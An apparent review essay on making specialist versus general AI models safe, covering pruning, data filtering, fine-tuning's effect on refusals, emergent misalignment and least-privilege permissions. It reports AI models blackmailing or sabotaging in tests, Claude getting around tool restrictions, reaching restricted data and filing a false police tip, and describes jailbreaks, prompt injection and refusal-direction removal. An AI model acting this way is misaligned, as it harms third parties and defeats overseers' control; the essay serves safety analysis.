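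After retraining, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts with the lowest scores. In one comparison, the researchers removed half of the neurons and a fifth of the channels that carry information between layers. Pruning by score gave a better model at first, but by the time retraining had brought that model back to the original loss of about 1.3, the randomly pruned one had reached 1.301. So the researchers had not used the scores to find a set of Python neurons that the model depended on. One reason may be that skills are spread across the network, as Michaud and colleagues think. The scores may also be at fault, because they are quick estimates that matched the true effects fairly well for neurons (a correlation of 0.80) but hardly at all for channels (0.05).

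Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure what the pruned Llama models could still do outside Python, which is the most important thing to know for safety. In their main language-model comparison, they also dropped the group-lasso step that had reliably removed the unwanted skill in the puzzle networks, because plain pruning and retraining was more efficient. A company that used only pruning and retraining would get a smaller model that was good at Python, but it would have to test for itself whether the model could still write a phishing email.

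### What specialized neurons would make possible

Research from late 2026 seems to point the other way. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative signals separately, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the figure depends on what counts as one job. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases sampled.

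Developers may not be able to remove a skill by deleting a few neurons, because many neurons can serve the same skill even if each has only one function. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports a similar result in an experimental design with unusually readable units. Removing one unit barely changed the predictions, because training had stored the same feature in many places.

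A neuron's single job can also serve several skills. Shone and Dunlap describe, for example, a neuron in a Llama model that adds the name "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Deleting the neuron to make the model worse at hacking would also affect the model's knowledge of the Bible.

Some behavior depends on very few neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes six neurons involved in predictions around the word "an". The researchers switched off nearly all of the 86,016 neurons in the same layers, keeping only these six and four that are always active, and the model still made most of these predictions. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) tested much broader abilities than choosing an article, using 46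 tasks in six models. Removing the neurons that mattered most for one task cut accuracy on other tasks in the same domain by 25.9% on average, and by substantially less in other domains. For example, when the researchers removed neurons for physical reasoning, the models reasoned badly but still wrote well-formed sentences.

That is evidence of specialization, and it makes targeted removal more plausible than the random-pruning result did. But the work on unlearning shows that a drop in accuracy right after removal doesn't prove the skill is gone for good. The researchers would also need to retrain the damaged models briefly and check which skills return. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that separate subsets of a group of neurons could sometimes perform the same function, especially when the model's confidence in its answer was low. Deleting one subset may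 therefore leave a substitute in place.

Finding everything that supports a skill could get harder as models grow, even if each neuron is easy to understand. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, measures how many neurons a model needs for each word or piece of a word to keep its predictions nearly unchanged. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest.

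For now, specialized neurons are probably more useful for inspecting a model than for narrowing it. A company supplying a claims model to an insurer could use them to look for leftover hacking knowledge. Removing the model's ability to write manipulative letters would be much harder, because it uses most of the same language skills to write honest ones.

### Training only on the narrow task

A developer can avoid leftover general abilities by starting with random weights and training only on data from the domain. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues, 2026) describes Mini-Enedina, a language model with 37.5 million weights that analyzes how loaded shafts bend. The team trained it this way on 60,000 problems that software had generated and solved. On 6,000 new problems of the same kind, every answer had the correct structure. When asked about history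 or literature, the model repeated itself and produced nonsense.

Mini-Enedina is narrow in that it can't do tasks other than its own. Its designers would ideally like it to refuse those tasks, but it doesn't. They did not compare it with a general model fine-tuned on the same problems, so it is unclear whether training it from scratch made it any better at its own job.

Some skills may be nearly impossible to learn from examples of that skill alone. Michaud and colleagues showed this with a larger version of their parity puzzle, which had 64 data digits. The answer to each of four simple questions depended on four of those digits, and the answer to a combined question depended on all 16. The network had to discover which digits mattered. When the training data included the simple questions, 27 of 40 networks learned the combined one within two billion examples, typically within 200 million.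 When every example was of the combined question, none of the 40 learned it within two billion.

The broader training seems to help because the network can learn four small skills in its first layer and combine the four answers in its second, so it never has to search for the right 16 digits all at once. Networks with only one hidden layer learned more slowly, and fewer of them succeeded (19 of 40), which fits this explanation.

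Michaud and colleagues describe the puzzle as fairly contrived and note that self-driving cars don't need training on a broad collection of text. Nobody knows how many real tasks resemble the puzzle. Reading a customer's letter about a burst pipe probably does to some extent, since it draws on grammar, everyday physics and a sense of what people leave out. A model would learn these poorly from an archive of 20,000 claims. Mini-Enedina's developers could generate as many correct shaft problems as they wanted, but an insurer has no equation that produces realistic customer letters.

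### Filtering the training text

A developer can also narrow a model by removing chosen subjects from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights after filtering out text related to biological threats. They used a list of technical terms, and their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two of them, or 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. The filtered models did about as badly as guessing on the harder form of a test of that knowledge, and they did no worse than unfiltered models on unrelated tests.

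The filtered models also resisted relearning the dangerous knowledge, even after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific text. This was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly disabled a leading safeguard that used adapters to scramble dangerous knowledge. A company that fine-tunes a model for claims could undo that kind of safeguard without meaning to.

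Filtering has a large gap, however. When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, the model used it well. A specialist with a search tool could look up what its developer left out of its training, so the protection also depends on what the specialist is permitted to access.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found filtering easier to undo. In *DETER*, they removed the most medical 20% of the training text for a model with about a billion weights, then fine-tuned the model on medical papers. After only 100,000 tokens, less than a typical novel, it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered text. This result is compatible with that of O'Brien and colleagues, who used a larger model and tested specific facts about biological threats. Predicting medical papers is a looser test, and a model may improve on it partly by picking up their style. Still, a claim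 that a model resists fine-tuning is hard to interpret without knowing how much fine-tuning was done and how the model was tested afterward.

Glarou and Jaggi also strengthened filtering by adding, after every 50 ordinary training steps, one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical text. This hardly affected the model's general performance. Undoing the result took training on 2.09 million tokens, over 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and the advantage over filtering alone grew with model size. Even so, a determined attacker could easily find that much text, which is perhaps 20 novels' worth.

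### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filtering requires the developer to find the unwanted text, and filters make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that when O'Brien and colleagues' classifier caught 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A less strict filter would keep more harmless text but let more hazardous text through.

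Their alternative is to let the model learn the dangerous subject in a part that the developer can delete. They reserve some neurons and other components in each layer for that subject. When the model trains on text a classifier has labeled dangerous, only the reserved weights change. When it trains on text labeled safe, the reserved part is turned off, so the rest of the model learns to work without it. Training on text without a confident label can change all the weights. After training, the developer deletes the reserved part by setting its weights to zero.

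This method tolerates labeling mistakes better than filtering does. Once the reserved part has begun to specialize, unlabeled text on the subject also changes mostly that part. Shilov and colleagues tested this by removing biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. Relearning biology took 92 million tokens, against 13 million for a model that had gone through a standard unlearning method. Strict filtering also reached 92 million, but it had removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science along with biology. The new method made training on general knowledge about 6% slower.

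*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for each sensitive subject. The most realistic experiment covered four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A developer can switch the modules for each subject on or off, so one training run produces 16 possible versions of the model. In models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, removing a module worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data. It also resisted fine-tuning on about half a million tokens roughly as well as filtering did, although the researchers expect larger attacks to recover some of the knowledge.

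A model can keep some of its ability on a subject after the module for that subject is removed. Roland and colleagues measure what remains by finding how far into training an ordinary model reaches the same performance on the subject. In an early test on children's stories, a model without the module for stories about deadlines still matched an ordinary model that was 61% of the way through training. Separate filtering removed no more of the ability, at 65%. Much of what helps a model predict a story about a deadline also helps it predict any other story, and no module holds that general skill.

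Both methods must be applied during the original training, which an insurer doesn't control. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a way to move hazardous knowledge into designated "expert" blocks after that training, in models that send each token through a few of many such blocks. The developer trains the designated experts on the hazardous text and trains the others on general text without using the designated ones, so that the old copies of the knowledge decay. The resulting model still has to pass the test that unlearning fails, because the knowledge was once spread through its other weights.

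Filtering and removable modules also leave a model more general than an insurer might expect, because they remove only chosen areas of knowledge. A model without knowledge of virology is still a general assistant that can write software, plan a trip and draft a persuasive letter. To get a model that can only process claims, a developer would have to identify and remove every other ability, including ones that nobody thought to list. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, none of the company's production models use GRAM, and they may never use it.

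Anthropic also warns that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate the two. Fraud detection may be one of them, because a model that can tell a forged repair invoice from a real one has learned what makes an invoice convincing, which is much of what it would need to forge one.

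## What narrow training does to a model's refusals and values

A specialist model made by fine-tuning usually keeps abilities that its owner doesn't want anyone to use, so the owner still depends on it to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning can weaken those refusals. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) cites several studies in which models became more willing to help with harmful requests even after fine-tuning on harmless examples. The effect varies widely, and some specialists refuse more than the models they came from.

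### Medical specialists

Medical models are useful for comparison because developers have published many of them along with the general models they started from. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JMedEthicBench*, tested 22 models on conversations in Japanese that try to persuade a model to break medical ethics. They took 67 guidelines from the Japan Medical Association, had AI models write requests that violate them, and used another model to find seven strategies for getting around a refusal. In one example, the user opens with an innocent academic question, recasts it as creative writing, and then asks for something openly harmful. The test used 2,345 three-turn conversations, and two language models scored every answer from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest).

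Two of the medical models were fine-tuned versions of general Qwen3 models. The general model with 8 billion weights scored 5.60, and its medical version scored 4.50. At 32 billion weights, the scores were 6.40 and 4.85. Medical training left the larger model less safe than the smaller general one. The medical models were also weaker in English, so the language of the test doesn't explain the result. The two judges often disagreed about single answers (a correlation of 0.64), but their average scores for whole models were closely correlated (0.975).

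However, both of these medical models come from one developer, and a different training method might have done less damage. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) made a larger comparison, of 14 medical models with their general counterparts, and had mixed results. Each model chose the actions of a robot in a simulated hospital room and received 270 harmful orders, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give one patient another patient's medication. Nakao and Takemoto then counted how often the responses violated medical ethics.

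Only seven of the 14 medical models were safer than their counterparts. The medical models' average violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.451). The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than the models they came from, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. The smaller version of Google's MedGemma was less safe than its counterpart, and the larger version was safer.

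Some of these general models already carried out most harmful orders, so medical training couldn't make them much worse. Developers built five of the six medical families at least partly on Meta's Llama models, and every model in the study's Llama group had a violation rate above 60%.

The choice of base model mattered more than medical training. Larger and newer models tended to be safer. Across all 72 models in the study, the median violation rate was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for models with downloadable weights. This gap puts specialists at a disadvantage, because a company that wants full control over fine-tuning needs downloadable weights. The insurer's model might therefore have weaker refusals even before the insurer trains it on claims.

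### Small models and curly apostrophes

Specialists are often small, to save money, and the evidence shows milder effects in small models. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, trained three models with 1 to 2.6 billion weights on healthcare, legal and financial data. The 216 training runs covered every combination of model, subject, two versions of the data, four training methods and three random seeds. Each trained model was tested on 200 harmful requests and on a truthfulness test of questions that models often answer fluently but wrongly.

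The table gives the results of ordinary adapter training on clean data.

| Model | Measure | Before | Healthcare | Legal | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | Harmful requests not refused | 1.5% | 11.8% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Gemma-2 2B | Truthfulness score | 53.1 | 46.2 | 52.3 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Harmful requests not refused | 8.5% | 13.3% | 10.2% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Truthfulness score | 43.4 | 40.8 | 45.6 | 45.6 |
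| TinyLlama 1B | Harmful requests not refused | 100% | 97.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| TinyLlama 1B | Truthfulness score | 37.4 | 36.7 | 37.0 | 35.5 |

For the two models that refused some harmful requests before fine-tuning, the share they didn't refuse rose by 3.3 percentage points on average, or about seven requests out of 200. Gemma's healthcare version changed most, from three unrefused requests to about 24. Truthfulness fell clearly in Gemma after healthcare and finance training but rose slightly in Llama after legal and finance training. Paramkusham also trained on data with added misleading statements and some wrong labels, which made no consistent difference. TinyLlama refused nothing even before fine-tuning, so small size alone doesn't make a model safe.

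An earlier version of the same study reported that Llama 3.2 1B seemed to comply with 70.2% of harmful requests after legal training. The scoring program searched the start of each answer for 24 phrases, such as "I cannot", and counted any answer without one as compliance. Some of the phrases contained a straight apostrophe, but the retrained model often wrote "I can't" with a curly one. When Paramkusham corrected for this, the figure fell to 10.2%.

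This kind of error is a particular risk in research on fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes a model's style as well as its behavior. A program that recognizes refusals by their wording can count a refusal in a new style as compliance. The corrected score also has a weakness, because it counts confused or useless answers as compliance, and a model with a billion weights probably gives many such answers. Liu and colleagues and Nakao and Takemoto had language models judge the content of the answers, so an apostrophe is unlikely to have caused this error in their results.

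### Why refusals weaken

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can subtract the average activations for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. The result is a direction in the space of possible activations, and in many models it controls refusal. Pushing the activations in that direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing the direction makes it comply with harmful ones.

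Asif and Amiri tracked a small group of refusal directions while fine-tuning a Llama model with 8 billion weights on just 10 harmful examples. As training went on, harmful prompts produced less activity along those directions, the directions shifted, and the model complied with harmful requests more often. Training on 10 harmful examples amounts to a deliberate attack, though, and ordinary claims data may not displace refusals in the same way.

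Their remedy, also called RefusalGuard, leaves the model's weights fixed and trains small modules that edit its activations. It adds a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = average of ‖P(h′ − h)‖²

Here h is an activation before the edit and h′ is the same activation after it. P keeps only the part of the change that lies along the refusal directions. Suppose an edit would move an activation by 3 along a refusal direction and by 4 along an unrelated one. The penalty is 3² = 9. The move of 4 adds nothing to the penalty, so the model can still use the unrelated direction to learn the new task. Asif and Amiri report that models trained this way resisted harmful requests about as well as the originals and remained competitive on the new tasks.

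### Repairing a model after fine-tuning

A company that has already fine-tuned its specialist could try SPECTRA, a method described by Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*. It takes the refusal direction r from the original model and adds it to the specialist's weights. The change is designed to act mainly on prompts that resemble harmful ones:

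h′ = h + βr

The number β is large when the model's activations look like those for harmful prompts and close to zero otherwise, so ordinary work should be almost unaffected. Chhabra and colleagues report that their models kept their specialist knowledge and that refusals of harmless requests rarely increased.

In a preliminary test, they applied a simpler version of the repair to a medical Llama 2 model. They then attacked the model with GCG, an automated method that searches for text that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. The attack's success rate fell from 31% before the repair to 4% after it. Even before the repair, the model had refused every plain harmful request in their test, so a company that tried only plain requests would have missed the weakness.

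Other repairs failed or had serious side effects. Paramkusham tried three on the small models:

- Training on pairs of better and worse answers changed almost nothing, because the models barely learned to tell the two apart.
- Mixing general conversations meant to teach safety into the specialist data made matters worse. The share of harmful requests that the two safety-trained models didn't refuse rose by another 9.6 points on average. Three runs of Gemma on financial data, identical except for the random seed, ended at 2%, 15% and 69.5%.
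- Merging in a separately trained safety adapter left refusals roughly as they were but cost Gemma another 3.8 points of truthfulness.

The safety data itself probably caused the problem. It consisted of answers that people had preferred in earlier research, and most were helpful replies rather than refusals. Training on those answers alone raised Gemma's rate from 1.5% to 24.5%. The results also varied among the three Gemma runs, so if a company retrains its specialist every few months, a good test result for one version may not hold for the next.

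The easiest fix is to add a safety reminder to the model's instructions. When Nakao and Takemoto told the 17 least safe models in their study to be responsible and not to produce harmful content, the average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. The reminder also raised the small MedGemma model's refusal rate for harmless orders from 7% to 96.3%, which would make it useless as a hospital assistant.

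### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, a model trained on bad examples from one narrow area gives harmful answers to ordinary questions, whereas a model with weakened refusals still has to be asked before it does harm. Betley, Tan and colleagues made the effect widely known in 2025 with *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user about them. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, its answers were broadly misaligned.

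Betley and colleagues trained other copies on different data to find the cause. Secure code didn't produce the effect, so programming as such wasn't responsible. Data from research on jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to comply with harmful requests, didn't produce it either. A set of "evil numbers" did. These were number sequences from a model told to be malicious, and they included numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

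The researchers later repeated the experiment on models that had not yet learned to act as assistants. When the training text labeled the author of the insecure code "Assistant", the probability of a misaligned answer was 58.2%, against 2.6% after training on secure code. When the label was "User_2", the probabilities were 5.6% and 1.6%. The model seems to have learned something about the assistant's character and applied it to everything the assistant says.

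This result is evidence against the idea that narrow training produces narrow behavior. The training data covered a single task, but it changed the model's answers about people and politics as well as code. A specialist fraud model could likewise learn bad behavior from its claims data and repeat it when writing to customers.

### What shapes the effect

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a way to teach a model a narrow lesson without the broad side effects. They fine-tuned models on risky financial advice and other narrow subjects. In most cases, the better a model learned the training examples, the more misaligned it became elsewhere. They also tried different schedules for the size of the training steps, but none produced a model that learned the examples equally well and behaved much better in general.

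The effect also depends on the model before fine-tuning and on the question. Zhang and colleagues recorded how models represented test questions internally before the narrow training. From those records alone, they could predict 20% to 50% of the variation in how misaligned the answers to different questions were afterward. A developer might eventually use such predictions to decide which questions to test first.

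Their most troubling result is that training on seemingly good data can also make a model more misaligned. They collected chemistry questions from an online forum and trained one model on the highest-rated answer to each and another on the lowest-rated. Both became more misaligned in general, though the low-rated answers had a larger effect. Chemistry experts had presumably approved of the popular answers, so factual quality doesn't seem to be enough to prevent misalignment. One possible explanation is that any further training can overwrite some of the behavior a model learned late in its original training, and the model then reverts to patterns it learned earlier from text.

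Other researchers doubt how robust emergent misalignment is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on alternating rounds of risky and safe financial advice, using 6,000 pairs of answers to the same questions. They reproduced emergent misalignment, and at first it seemed very easy to reverse. About 40 safe examples restored the model's good behavior, which then lasted through another round of risky advice.

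The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched their lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and a second round of risky advice could misalign the model again. They also found no consistent link between bad behavior and the sudden internal changes that earlier research had treated as a characteristic sign of it. Rao and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is weaker than earlier papers claimed.

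Their length result seems to me to bear more on the cure than on the disease.

The model became misaligned after training on risky advice, whether or not lengths were matched. It did not recover quickly, so a company shouldn't count on a few dozen good examples to fix a model that has gone wrong. The study used only one base model and mostly one subject, and other models may react differently.

Rao and colleagues also ran a standard test of harmful requests and found no strong sign of misalignment on it. A model can therefore pass a refusal test and still give harmful answers to harmless questions. A company that fine-tunes a model needs to check how it responds to both kinds of prompt.

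### A company with good data

If an insurer's 20,000 old claims record honest and correct decisions, the secure-code result suggests that the insurer has little reason to expect broadly bad behavior from a model trained on them. The model is more likely to lose some of its refusals. That loss might be small, as in most of Paramkusham's runs, or substantial, as in the two Qwen3 medical models.

A harder problem is that the old decisions may have been bad. Suppose the insurer's staff had routinely rejected valid water-damage claims because few customers appealed. A model trained on those files would learn to reject such claims too, and it might also learn that the assistant is someone who cheats customers when possible. The experiments that produced strong emergent misalignment used data that was bad throughout, whereas an archive like this would be mostly sound, so they don't show how many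 unfair rejections it would take to change the model's behavior elsewhere.

The chemistry result suggests checking even an archive the insurer trusts. The insurer could ask the model the same few hundred everyday questions before and after fine-tuning, including some unrelated to insurance, and have people compare the answers without knowing which version wrote them.

### The case for one carefully trained assistant

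If bad behavior can spread from a narrow set of examples, good behavior might spread too. That would favor a general assistant with a carefully trained character over several specialists trained only to do a job.

The best evidence for this comes from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well only reduced misbehavior from 22% to 15%. When the assistant's answers also included its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

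A quite different set of examples worked better still. In these, the user faced the ethical dilemma and Claude only gave advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations matched the results from about 85 million tokens of the more similar dilemmas, and the model also did better on a broader set of behavior tests. In other experiments, training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about AIs that behave well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

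Anthropic sets out those principles in a document it calls a constitution. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the company was moving from simple lists of principles toward teaching Claude the reasons for them. Anthropic argues that a model has to apply broad principles to use good judgment in situations nobody foresaw. For example, a customer's letter about a burst pipe might mention that the family is sleeping in a car. A model trained only to score fraud would return a score, while an assistant with good judgment might also alert a person.

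Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* also states that rules make the most sense when mistakes would have severe consequences, when individual judgment may not be reliable enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. Much of an insurer's work meets these conditions. People have a motive to manipulate a system that approves payments, and a fixed payment limit is easier to check than a model's judgment. The argument from character is therefore stronger for jobs that involve unpredictable people than for routine ones.

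The insurer could try to have both by fine-tuning a well-trained assistant on its claims. Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvements from their documents survived later reinforcement learning, but that training also aimed to make the model harmless, so the result is little evidence that the improvements would survive fine-tuning on 20,000 insurance claims. Role restriction avoids this risk because it does not change the model's weights.

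Even restricting an assistant to a role may weaken its character. In one of Anthropic's test scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Companies often give their assistants a new name and personality, so the insurer might lose some of the benefit of Claude's training by renaming it. This was one scenario with an older model, but the insurer could easily test for this effect by running the same cases under both names.

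### How far good behavior spreads

Lindsey (2026), who also works at Anthropic, is much less optimistic about character training. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written in December, Lindsey says that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also notes that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions. These were general assistants, and their developers had put far more effort into their behavior than an insurer could.

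Some of Kutasov and colleagues' own results support this. Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained on dilemmas much like the blackmail test, reached a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods. The earlier Claude 4 models had learned good behavior almost entirely from conversations without tools, and Kutasov and colleagues think this is largely why they behaved badly when they could use tools. Adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations helped, even though the model never needed to use them.

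Bad behavior may also spread more easily than good behavior. Rao and colleagues needed only 6,000 examples of risky financial advice to affect a model's answers on other subjects, while 10,000 examples of good conduct barely helped Claude with dilemmas like those in the examples. The experiments used different models and tests, so the comparison is rough. If it holds, a company has more to lose from careless fine-tuning than to gain from adding a few good examples.

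An insurer that chooses one assistant for its character therefore relies on training that the developer tested mostly in other settings. Before giving the assistant access to payments, the insurer could write a few hundred difficult claims cases, such as one in which a manager asks it to suppress a valid claim, and test how it responds when it has the tools it would use at work.

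## What restricted permissions and divided roles prevent

An insurer can test an assistant's character to learn how it will probably behave. Permissions limit the damage when it behaves badly anyway, because ordinary software enforces them regardless of the model's output.

### Least privilege

Least privilege is an old rule of computer security, under which each part of a system gets only the access its job needs. The role that reads the insurer's mail has no need to send money, so it gets no payment tool. The insurer might set up its four roles like this:

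| Role | What it can read | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Mail reader | Incoming letters | Fill in a claim form with fixed fields |
| Coverage checker | The claim form and the customer's policy | Mark the claim as covered or not covered |
| Fraud checker | The claim form, invoices and fraud records | Return a score from 0 to 100 |
| Payer | Approved claims | Pay up to $5,000 to the bank account on file |

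Suppose a fraudster's letter contains a hidden instruction for the AI to send $40,000 to a foreign account. This attack, called prompt injection, can work because a language model receives its instructions and the letter as one stream of text. A general assistant with access to the mailbox and an unlimited payment tool might send the money. In the pipeline, the mail reader can't pay anyone, and the claim form has no field for a bank account. The mail reader could still fill in a false claim, but two other roles would have to accept it, and the payer could then send at most $5,000 to the customer's own account.

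These limits fail if they have gaps. If the mail reader can also update customers' details, someone could send one letter to change the bank account on file and another a week later to claim the money. A cap on each payment does not limit the total, since 200 payments of $5,000 come to $1 million. The insurer would also need caps per claim and per day, and a separate process for changing bank details.

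These protections work whether the model behind a role is general or specialist. The payment software compares the requested amount with the cap, so it would reject a request for $5,001 from either kind. If the insurer gave all four jobs to one assistant, it could keep the payment cap but would lose the separation between the letters and the payment tool, because whatever the assistant reads can influence its later steps. Role restriction lets the insurer keep the letters and the payment tool apart without training any specialists.

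One advantage of a specialist with few other abilities is that it's less likely to find a gap in its permissions that its owner missed. A general model that can write software has also learned a good deal about how software fails, which could help it find such gaps.

### Rules that software can enforce

Hong and colleagues measured how much of a company's policy ordinary code could enforce. They examined the rules for an agent that handled airline bookings, one that controlled functions in a car and one that worked with medical records. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%. The share was highest for the car (17 of 18) and lowest for medical records (34 of 57). Of the enforceable requirements, 95% needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it.

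The researchers then ran the agents with the full policy in their instructions and no code to enforce it. On the airline tasks, the agent broke at least one enforceable rule in 52% of tasks with GPT-4o and 20% with GPT-5. The medical agent, using GPT-5 and eight specific tools, broke rules in 23% of ordinary tasks and 62% of tasks where a simulated user tried to manipulate it. With generic tools that could send any request to the records system, those rates rose to 39% and 78%. A stronger model and narrower tools both reduced violations, but many remained.

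Once the code enforced the rules, violations fell to zero. This was inevitable, because the code rejected every request that broke a rule and the researchers counted only enforceable rules. The agents didn't become less useful, which is a more informative result. GPT-4o completed 48% of the airline tasks with enforcement and 36% without it. GPT-5 completed 72% of the in-car tasks with enforcement and 59% without it. Some of the other gains were small enough to be chance, but no agent did worse. Hong and colleagues think the error messages helped because they showed which rule a request had broken, so the agent could try something else.

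Code couldn't enforce about a quarter of the requirements. These concerned the agent's tone, invented facts, the order of steps in a conversation, and judgments such as whether a customer had explicitly asked for compensation. Companies can sometimes make such rules enforceable by redesigning the work. For example, if an airline wants the customer's details collected before the trip details, it could give the two stages to separate agents and prevent the second from starting until the first has finished. The real share of enforceable rules may differ from 74%, since language models wrote the medical policy and none of the three agents handled insurance.

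Permissions also don't prevent harm that a role can cause while doing its job. For example, a fraud checker can give high fraud scores to honest customers with poor English while staying within every limit in the table.

Narrow roles make such rules much easier to write. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 tests of agent safety and security and found only five with general rules precise enough to check, all for agents with a fixed set of tasks. An insurer can list what a payer must never do, but it would struggle to write a similar list for an assistant that may get any request from any employee. This seems to be the strongest safety argument for dividing the work, and it applies equally to a general model in a restricted role.

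### When Claude worked around restrictions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude had access to the real internet and submitted a sensitive form, reached data behind access restrictions, ran commands on a server and got around limits in its own web-reading tool. The cases occurred during tests and the company's own work, and some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal and considers these cases much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September.

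Most of the cases followed one pattern, which Anthropic calls persistence. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), this means that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. Similarly, if an insurer's payment tool rejects a payment of $8,000, the model may try two payments of $4,000, so the insurer has to decide in advance whether to allow that.

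The false tip shows a different weakness in instructions. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18, the model came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone matching the description, though the page contained no description. The police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them.

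The instructions for that test told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying they "did not rule out form submissions". A list of forbidden actions doesn't cover the ones its author forgot. Under least privilege, the browser would start unable to submit anything, and Anthropic would add only the permissions the test needed. A read-only browser would have stopped the tip even though nobody had thought about police websites.

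Fortune also reports a case in which Claude submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. A read-only browser would have prevented this too. Anthropic is changing Claude's training to make such behavior less likely. It has also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such actions. Unlike the training changes, this restriction doesn't rely on the model.

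Enforced limits can fail as well. Claude's web-reading tool had limits built into the software, but Claude got around them because another route was open. Persistence was useful in Hong and colleagues' experiments, where an agent that met a refusal could look for an allowed way to finish the task. It becomes dangerous when the owner has forgotten to close off a route that should not be allowed.

All these cases involved general models, and Anthropic didn't compare them with specialists doing the same work. They are good evidence against relying on instructions alone, but we can't tell from them whether a specialist would have stopped.

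### How errors add up across four steps

Dividing a claim among four roles also creates hand-offs, and a mistake at any step can spoil the result. Suppose each role gets 98% of claims right and the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. The share of claims that all four roles get right is:

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.922

That is about 92%, so if the insurer handles 1,000 claims a month, 78 of them go wrong somewhere. Now suppose a check after each step catches and corrects half of that step's errors. Each step then gets 99% of claims right:

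0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.961

The number of wrong claims falls from 78 to 39. The checks would also stop some correct claims, and each claim sent to a person for review costs money.

A general assistant that reads the letter, checks the policy, looks for fraud and pays has four chances to make a mistake, the same as a pipeline with a role for each step. But the assistant can look back at the letter, while each role in the pipeline has only the information passed to it. That separation keeps a fraudster's instructions away from the payer, and it can also keep useful facts from the roles that need them. If the mail reader writes "water damage, kitchen" and leaves out that the pipe had been leaking for months, the coverage checker may approve a claim that the policy excludes.

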